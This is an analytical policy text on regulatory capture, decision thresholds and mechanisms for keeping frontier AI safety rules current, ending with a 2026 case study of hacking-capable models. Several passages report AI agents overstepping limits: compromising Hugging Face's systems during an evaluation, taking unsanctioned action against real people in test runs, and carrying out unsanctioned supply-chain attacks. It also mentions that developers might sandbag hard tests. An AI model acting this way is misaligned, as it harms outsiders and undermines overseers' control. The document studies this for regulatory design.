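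Fan and Yao also examined 116 heavily discussed obligations that EPA had revised. Organisations supplied most of the comments on 87% of those with only editorial changes, compared with 57% of those with substantive ones. This is hard to reconcile with the agency simply conceding to organised interests that comment, though Fan and Yao could identify organisations only roughly, from the titles of comments. They conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because not everyone has the resources to find the obligations that matter and contest them. Their method starts with the published proposal, so it would miss any influence from the contacts that Wagner and colleagues counted.

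In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on AI policy to ten US federal agencies. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. But they left out reports attached to comments, which could contain much of the bulk that worries Wagner, and they didn't test whether the cited evidence changed a rule. They also review a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

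### Are fast or hidden procedures easier to capture?

Many technical updates attract little public attention. *Stakeholder participation in EU executive lawmaking*, by Strömvik and Verheij, covers the 1,254 delegated acts that the Commission adopted between 2010 and 2021. The Commission often skipped its open four-week feedback period and consulted selected parties instead, and its expert groups rarely included anyone from outside government. Campaigners and companies both lose a way to influence the rules as a result, but companies can more easily afford to find another.

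Standards committees are harder still to observe. The committee that writes standards for the AI Act does not publish its membership, so for *Bias baked in* (2025) the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part. Companies and consultancies accounted for 55% of them, and civil society for 9%. These percentages are rough, because people who advertise their work online may not be typical of the committee. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, and later learning that they all had the same manager. The Commission accepted that industry has a majority, called this a functional feature of highly technical standards, and said civil society was better represented than in other safety fields.

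Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before it approves them and is working to bring in more civil society groups. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

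Business seems to be less successful when it lobbies in public. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, found that citizen groups did better than business at lobbying EU legislators. Visibility does not guarantee that business will do worse, though. Cosmetics makers won their withdrawal periods in open negotiations, and SB 53 lost its updating power in a legislature.

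Acting quickly can also mean skipping safeguards. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had committed maladministration by not following its own rules on impact assessments and consultation for three legislative proposals it treated as urgent (Agence Europe, *European Ombudsman points to procedural shortcomings in Commission’s drafting*). Pacheco (2025) linked the reopening of the laws to outside lobbying. These proposals were for new laws, but officials rushing to update a technical list could be tempted to take the same shortcuts.

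Slow procedures give companies more time to lobby, and often more sales in the meantime, as happened with PFAS. PRAC is one of the fastest bodies in the table and one of the more open, which suggests that secrecy is a greater danger than speed. The evidence for this is thin, partly because researchers can count influence only where someone has recorded it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Under any evidence threshold, officials may act on a false alarm, as FDA may have done when it put its strongest warning on Chantix, or miss a real harm, as the French authorities did with Mediator. Requiring more proof makes false alarms rarer but missed harms more common, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error would do.

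Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C the cost of a needless measure and M the cost of a missed harm. If officials act, they make an error only when the harm is not real, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C. If they do nothing, it is p × M. They should act when doing nothing has the higher expected cost:

p × M > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + M) > C, and therefore:

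p > C / (C + M)

Suppose a medicine may cause €200 million of harm a year. A warning would cost €10 million, mainly because some patients would avoid a useful treatment, and a ban would cost €120 million. Either would prevent all the harm. Missing a real harm costs €200 million but saves the cost of the measure, so M is €190 million for the warning and €80 million for the ban. In the third row, few doctors read the warning, so it instead prevents only €20 million of harm.

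| Measure | Cost if needless (C) | Cost of missing the harm (M) | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | €10 million | €190 million | 10 / 200 = 5% |
| Ban | €120 million | €80 million | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| Warning that few doctors read | €10 million | €10 million | 10 / 20 = 50% |

If the evidence puts the probability at 20%, the regulator should issue the warning but not the ban. The expected cost of not warning is 0.2 × €190 million = €38 million, while the expected cost of a needless warning is 0.8 × €10 million = €8 million. The last row shows why the first valproate measures were poor value even though information costs little: a measure that hardly works needs much stronger evidence to justify its cost.

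Under the same formula, making a measure temporary does not by itself justify weaker proof. Suppose the regulator could suspend the medicine for three months until the results of a study are available. If the suspension costs a quarter as much as the ban and prevents a quarter of the harm, the threshold is 30 / 50, which is still 60%. But if patients can safely wait three months for treatment, the suspension may cost only €5 million, and the threshold falls to 10%. Temporary measures make most sense when the benefits of a product can wait and the injuries would be permanent.

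A 5% threshold will produce many false alarms. Nineteen out of twenty warnings that only just pass it will be needless. Doctors who see too many false alarms may stop reading the warnings, which would move the useful ones towards the third row of the table.

Under the formula, a company can also influence a decision without disputing the science, because manufacturers often supply the cost estimates. If one persuades officials that the warning would cost €50 million instead of €10 million, the threshold rises from 5% to 25%, and a regulator with evidence at 20% will not require the warning.

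The arithmetic is less useful for very large harms. If the possible harm were €20 billion, a measure costing €10 million would be worth taking at a probability of 0.05%. Hardly anyone can tell a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.01%, so the answer would depend on a guess. Almost any suspicion could then justify a measure, and the formula would be little help to officials choosing among dozens of suspicions.

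## Which mechanisms could keep AI safety requirements current

Frontier AI models change so quickly that a rule about one model may take effect after the developer has replaced it. Titanium dioxide, by contrast, did not change between 2016, when France proposed to classify it, and 2025, when the Court of Justice ruled on it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra, a model far better at hacking than its predecessor, and by late November it had launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

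Tests go out of date just as quickly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates frontier models, measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, whose 32 steps would take a human about 20 hours. The institute warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. OpenAI's newest models broke into it the first time the institute tested them. A regulation that had named The Last Ones as its official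 test in April would have been of little use by December.

Frontier models can also cause harm before release. A drug in development mainly endangers the volunteers in its trials, but a developer may run an unfinished model on computers connected to the internet, where it can affect outsiders. During a hacking evaluation, AI agents run by OpenAI compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 28 July, agents in an AI Security Institute test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. A check just before release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

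Frontier AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and a regulator can deal with each of them directly. The PFAS proposal, by contrast, drew comments from over 4,400 companies, organisations and individuals. But with so few developers, the regulator also has few independent experts to consult and depends more on each company's cooperation.

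### What approval regulation takes for granted

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines proposals to license frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed, for example by selling it. This veto helps the regulator keep its testing rules current, because a company that will need approval for its next product has a strong reason to follow new rules for the present one. The EU and state AI laws give no regulator a comparable veto over the release of a frontier model.

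Approval regulation depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. The regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software, and each change may alter the risk. These changes also make it harder to pool evidence. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they took the same drug, while reports about an AI model may concern versions too different to compare.

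The regulator must also know which harms to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely it is. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a frontier model, let alone estimate how likely each failure is. Testers tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

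Finally, officials have to know when development and testing are taking place. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and registration with the FDA, but AI developers do much of their work in private. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need huge data centres, whose operators could report them, but somebody would still have to check what the developer did there. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, while the Commission's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 people in August 2026.

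Evaluators have become better at measuring particular abilities since Carpenter and Ezell wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. If each run had the same independent chance of success, a model with a success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time, so the true rate under those conditions was probably higher. Regulators have good figures for some abilities but hardly any for the resulting harm. The test doesn't measure, for example, how many criminals would try to use such a model or how much damage they would do.

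Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The American drug law of 1906 let officials remove products from the market but not block most new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s and compulsory proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Regulators could learn in a similar way from lighter AI rules, such as reporting duties, though drug regulators had most of a century to do so. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach is weak against the most severe harms, which might be hard to recover from.

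### How far models move during a delay

Suppose the compute used to train the largest models grows by a factor of g each year. During a delay of L months it grows by:

growth during the delay = g^(L/12)

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) puts average growth in training compute between 2010 and 2024 at four to five times a year. The table applies both figures to delays in the European cases.

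| Delay | Months | Growth if g = 4 | Growth if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Austria's suspension of an AstraZeneca vaccine batch to PRAC's conclusion | 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Average time for the Commission to draft a REACH restriction | 9.9 | 3.1 times | 3.8 times |
| Average time for the Commission to draft an addition to Annex XIV | 14.9 | 5.6 times | 7.4 times |
| From RAC's opinion on TPO to the Commission's delegated act | 25 | 18 times | 29 times |

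The same formula gives the longest delay that keeps growth within a factor of k:

L = 12 × log k ÷ log g

For a new rule to bind by the time the largest training runs have doubled in compute, the whole update must take at most six months if that compute grows fourfold a year, or just over five months if it grows fivefold. The AI Act's objection period alone would take up at least half of that time.

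Training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Kolt and colleagues explain that a model's average error in training falls fairly predictably as developers add compute, but particular abilities are much harder to forecast and can seem to appear suddenly. Training compute also leaves out the computing power used to run a model. Mythos Preview kept making progress on the cyber ranges up to the AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute expected it to improve further with more. The same model can therefore be more dangerous when a user has a larger budget for running it.

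Regulators could measure abilities directly, which would be more relevant than measuring compute. The AI Security Institute estimates a "time horizon" for hacking, based on how long human experts need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon, at 80% reliability, was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the 9.9 months that the Commission takes on average to draft a restriction, the horizon would grow by a factor of 4.3 on the newer estimate and 2.4 on the older one. Later models exceeded the earlier projections, so a regulator that relied on last year's trend could be badly wrong.

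### Principles first, rules later

If detailed rules age this fast, legislators could start with fewer of them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends at first requiring frontier developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, rather than rules that require a particular test or training method. The difference is like that between telling motorists to drive at a reasonable speed and setting a limit of 70 miles per hour.

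They argue that the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers employ many of the best researchers. Officials who fix a method too early may therefore choose a bad one and discourage companies from finding a better one. Schuett and colleagues also think regulators can judge a company's precautions more easily than they can design them. In their view, the requirements should become more specific as good practice becomes clearer and regulators gain expertise. Some could be specific already, such as those listing the facts that a developer must report about a model.

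They propose overseeing developers because they expect competition to make companies spend too little on safety. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to release. Regulators would need powers to investigate and to correct inadequate practices, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent evaluators would also test the models.

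Broad principles are harder to enforce than specific rules. A regulator can quickly check whether a company ran a required test, but may spend months arguing about whether a model is "safe". Schuett and colleagues think large frontier developers can cope with the legal uncertainty, but the regulator may be less able to cope with the arguments. Even if judging a safety case is easier than writing one, an official has to know enough to notice what the developer left out. Much of that knowledge comes from the developers, and Schuett and colleagues accept that working closely with them creates a risk of regulatory capture.

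It is also unclear who would decide that practice had matured enough for a specific rule. A developer that benefits from a vague duty can always say that the science is still changing. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting a date by which the regulator must either replace each principle with a rule or explain publicly why it has not. Detailed rules can also come first, as they did in American nuclear regulation, which later moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues would themselves prefer more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if researchers outside the companies could develop them equally well, or if legal certainty mattered most.

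A principle such as the duty to follow the "state of the art" in the EU's code of practice can become stricter without a formal procedure, as it can for medical devices, but the regulator has to prove that a company has fallen behind accepted practice. A handful of developers largely determine accepted practice in frontier AI, so the duty needs a minimum standard that they cannot lower together.

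### Thresholds that move or expire

Legislators can also write future changes into the original rule. For example, a law could multiply its compute threshold by four every year. Each increase would happen on time, nobody would have to prove it was necessary, and companies could lobby only over the formula.

The formula could easily be wrong, however. Suppose the largest model uses ten times the threshold, and the threshold grows fourfold a year while compute only doubles. The threshold overtakes the largest model after t years, when:

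10 × 2^t = 4^t

This gives t = log 10 ÷ log 2, or about 3.3 years, after which the law would cover no new models. If compute grew fivefold instead, the law would gradually cover more models. That would be a safer error, but it would leave supervisors less time for each one. Older dangers do not shrink as models improve, so a rising threshold works better for deciding which developers need the closest supervision than for deciding which precautions a dangerous model needs.

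An expiry date forces a review of a rule, because whoever wants to keep it has to justify it. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governance institutions tend to prefer stability to revision, so rules often survive after the evidence has changed. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, likewise argues that specific rules must be allowed to end.

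The risk of capture depends on what happens when a safety requirement expires. A developer that dislikes the requirement can escape it by delaying renewal if it simply lapses, but has a reason to supply evidence promptly if a stricter one takes its place. For instance, the AI Act's compute threshold could drop each year unless the Commission confirmed or replaced the current figure. Officials might still renew the old figure without much thought, and legislators might postpone the stricter one, as they repeatedly postponed the certificate deadlines for medical devices.

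### A committee with deadlines

An expert committee could handle changes that can't be written into a formula in advance. PRAC, the European committee on drug safety, is a useful model because it must make urgent recommendations within 60 days. For AI, a time limit would also have to bind the body that makes the final decision, which RAC's deadline for chemicals does not do. The committee's recommendation could take effect automatically unless the Commission rejected it, with reasons, within 15 days.

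The committee could act on its scientific judgement without proving that a model had already hurt anyone. It would need to keep a careful written record, since an EU court could annul its work for failing to explain a single factor. Its questions should be much narrower than the ones SEAC considered on PFAS. For example, it could decide whether a test still distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

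Finding members would be difficult because conflict-of-interest rules as strict as PRAC's would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best. These experts could give evidence without voting, and the committee could publish both their evidence and any dissenting opinions. Developers would still have influence through the information they supplied, but outsiders could see more of that information.

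A committee also needs a way to receive new evidence. Schrepel proposes that national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups should all be able to trigger a review once a predetermined threshold is met. This would end the Commission's monopoly on starting revisions of the AI Act, and the threshold would limit frivolous requests. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) finds that the Act provides for regulators to learn from experience but does not establish a clear technical system for passing test evidence from developers up to the Commission. The paper proposes shared testing environments that would produce consistent, reproducible results. These could make evidence about different models easier to compare, which is one of the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell found missing, but they would not help with dangers that nobody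 has written a test for.

### Temporary measures

Some dangers require a response in less than 60 days. A regulator could be allowed to impose a measure for, say, 90 days as soon as an incident occurs or a model passes a set level on a test. The measure might require the developer to limit certain abilities to approved users, or to disconnect an unreleased model from the internet. Kolt and colleagues defend early action by comparing it with border closures in a pandemic, which work best before the disease has spread, when information is still incomplete. As with medicines, weak evidence can be enough to justify a restriction if users can safely wait for access.

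Whether a requirement applies to a model can depend heavily on which test the regulator chooses. In one hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into the target, Zero Energy, in every run it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On another set of 226 hacking challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. A requirement that applied to any model with a success rate above 50% would have covered GPT-6 Astra on the first test but not on the second. A regulator therefore needs several tests and a rule for what to do when their results conflict.

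If high scores lead to restrictions, developers may also avoid the hardest tests or make only a half-hearted attempt at them. Public evaluators would therefore need their own access to the models, and a missing result should lead to the same restrictions as a high score. Incidents also need a careful definition, because one based mainly on death or injury, like California's, could miss an event such as the one on 28 July.

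Lobbying would probably peak when the 90 days ended. Automatic expiry would prevent a repeat of the long-lived warning on Chantix, but would also let a developer wait for a restriction to lapse. The regulator could ask the expert committee to decide, before the temporary measure expires, whether to replace it with a lasting one.

### Change plans, standards and audited frameworks

A frontier developer could submit a plan like those the FDA approves for medical devices. The plan would specify what the developer will do when a model reaches each level of ability, and which results will show that the new safeguards work. Once a regulator had approved the plan, the developer could release improved models without a new application if they met its conditions.

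This would be as quick as a voluntary framework, but the company could not relax the conditions on its own. The regulator would need enough expertise to reject a weak plan, and a way to deal with abilities that nobody foresaw. An approved plan from early 2026 might have relied on The Last Ones as a test. A plan should therefore state when a test has become too easy, for example once any model succeeds in nine runs out of ten, and how the regulator will replace it. Plans would have to be compulsory, since few makers of AI medical devices have chosen to use them.

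Technical standards are slow to write and industry tends to dominate the drafting, so they suit methods that are already settled. Recognising an existing test, as the FDA does, can be much faster than writing a standard. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards should specify the result where techniques are still changing. A standard could set how well a model must resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, and let developers choose the method.

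Under the last option, developers would keep writing their own frameworks and outside auditors would check them. This is fast and needs the least proof, but it is also the easiest option for developers to weaken. A public authority could appoint the auditors and ask them to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, as well as whether developers keep their commitments. Someone must also act on the findings. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

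### One jump in hacking ability

Events in 2026 allow a rough comparison of these mechanisms. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework, the first OpenAI model to do so. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

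Three months later, on 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided outside confirmation. The simulated network had strong security controls and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

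The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off their hacking safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results are strong evidence of the models' ability but do not show that a member of the public could do the same with the released version. They would be a much stronger argument for requiring safeguards than for banning the model.

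The table assumes that each mechanism had already been in force when OpenAI made its announcement.

| Mechanism | What it would have changed | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold that moves or expires | Very little, because the rules would have covered OpenAI anyway | – |
| "State of the art" duty | Other developers with similar models would have had to consider matching OpenAI's safeguards | From 1 September, if a regulator enforced it |
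| Temporary measure | Binding limits on access to hacking abilities for 90 days | 2 September |
| Expert committee | A lasting requirement for all models at this level | 15 November, allowing 60 days for advice and 15 for the decision |
| Approved change plan | OpenAI would have had to meet conditions that a regulator had approved in advance | Before the release of GPT-6 Astra |
| New standard | A common test for attacks on well-protected networks | February 2030, if it took 41 months like the first AI Act standard |
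| Developer's framework with outside audit | An auditor would have checked whether OpenAI followed its framework | The next audit, up to a year later |

These dates depend on accepting OpenAI's own assessment as evidence. If the committee had waited for the institute's report, its advice would have been due on 30 January 2027 and the decision on 14 February. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it, so a regulator with immediate access to the results could have imposed a temporary measure before the launch.

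OpenAI's own framework was the first to produce any change. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards and initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. A regulator could hardly have reacted faster, because OpenAI had the evidence first. But OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical" and decided when its safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection may stop some of the rest, but no outside authority had to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable.

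Independent tests could also have given officials a different picture of the model's behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never attacked systems outside its task in simulations designed to tempt it to do so. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, also in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests measured different things, so both results may be correct. A regulator relying only on OpenAI's tests would have missed the institute's finding.

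An earlier start would have helped more than a faster procedure. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, this suggested that progress was not limited to one family of models. A committee that began work at the end of April could have decided by mid-July what developers must do once a model can break into a well-protected network, weeks before OpenAI announced that it had such a model. But in April the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The committee could have started then only if the law allowed it to prepare for an ability that no test had yet demonstrated.
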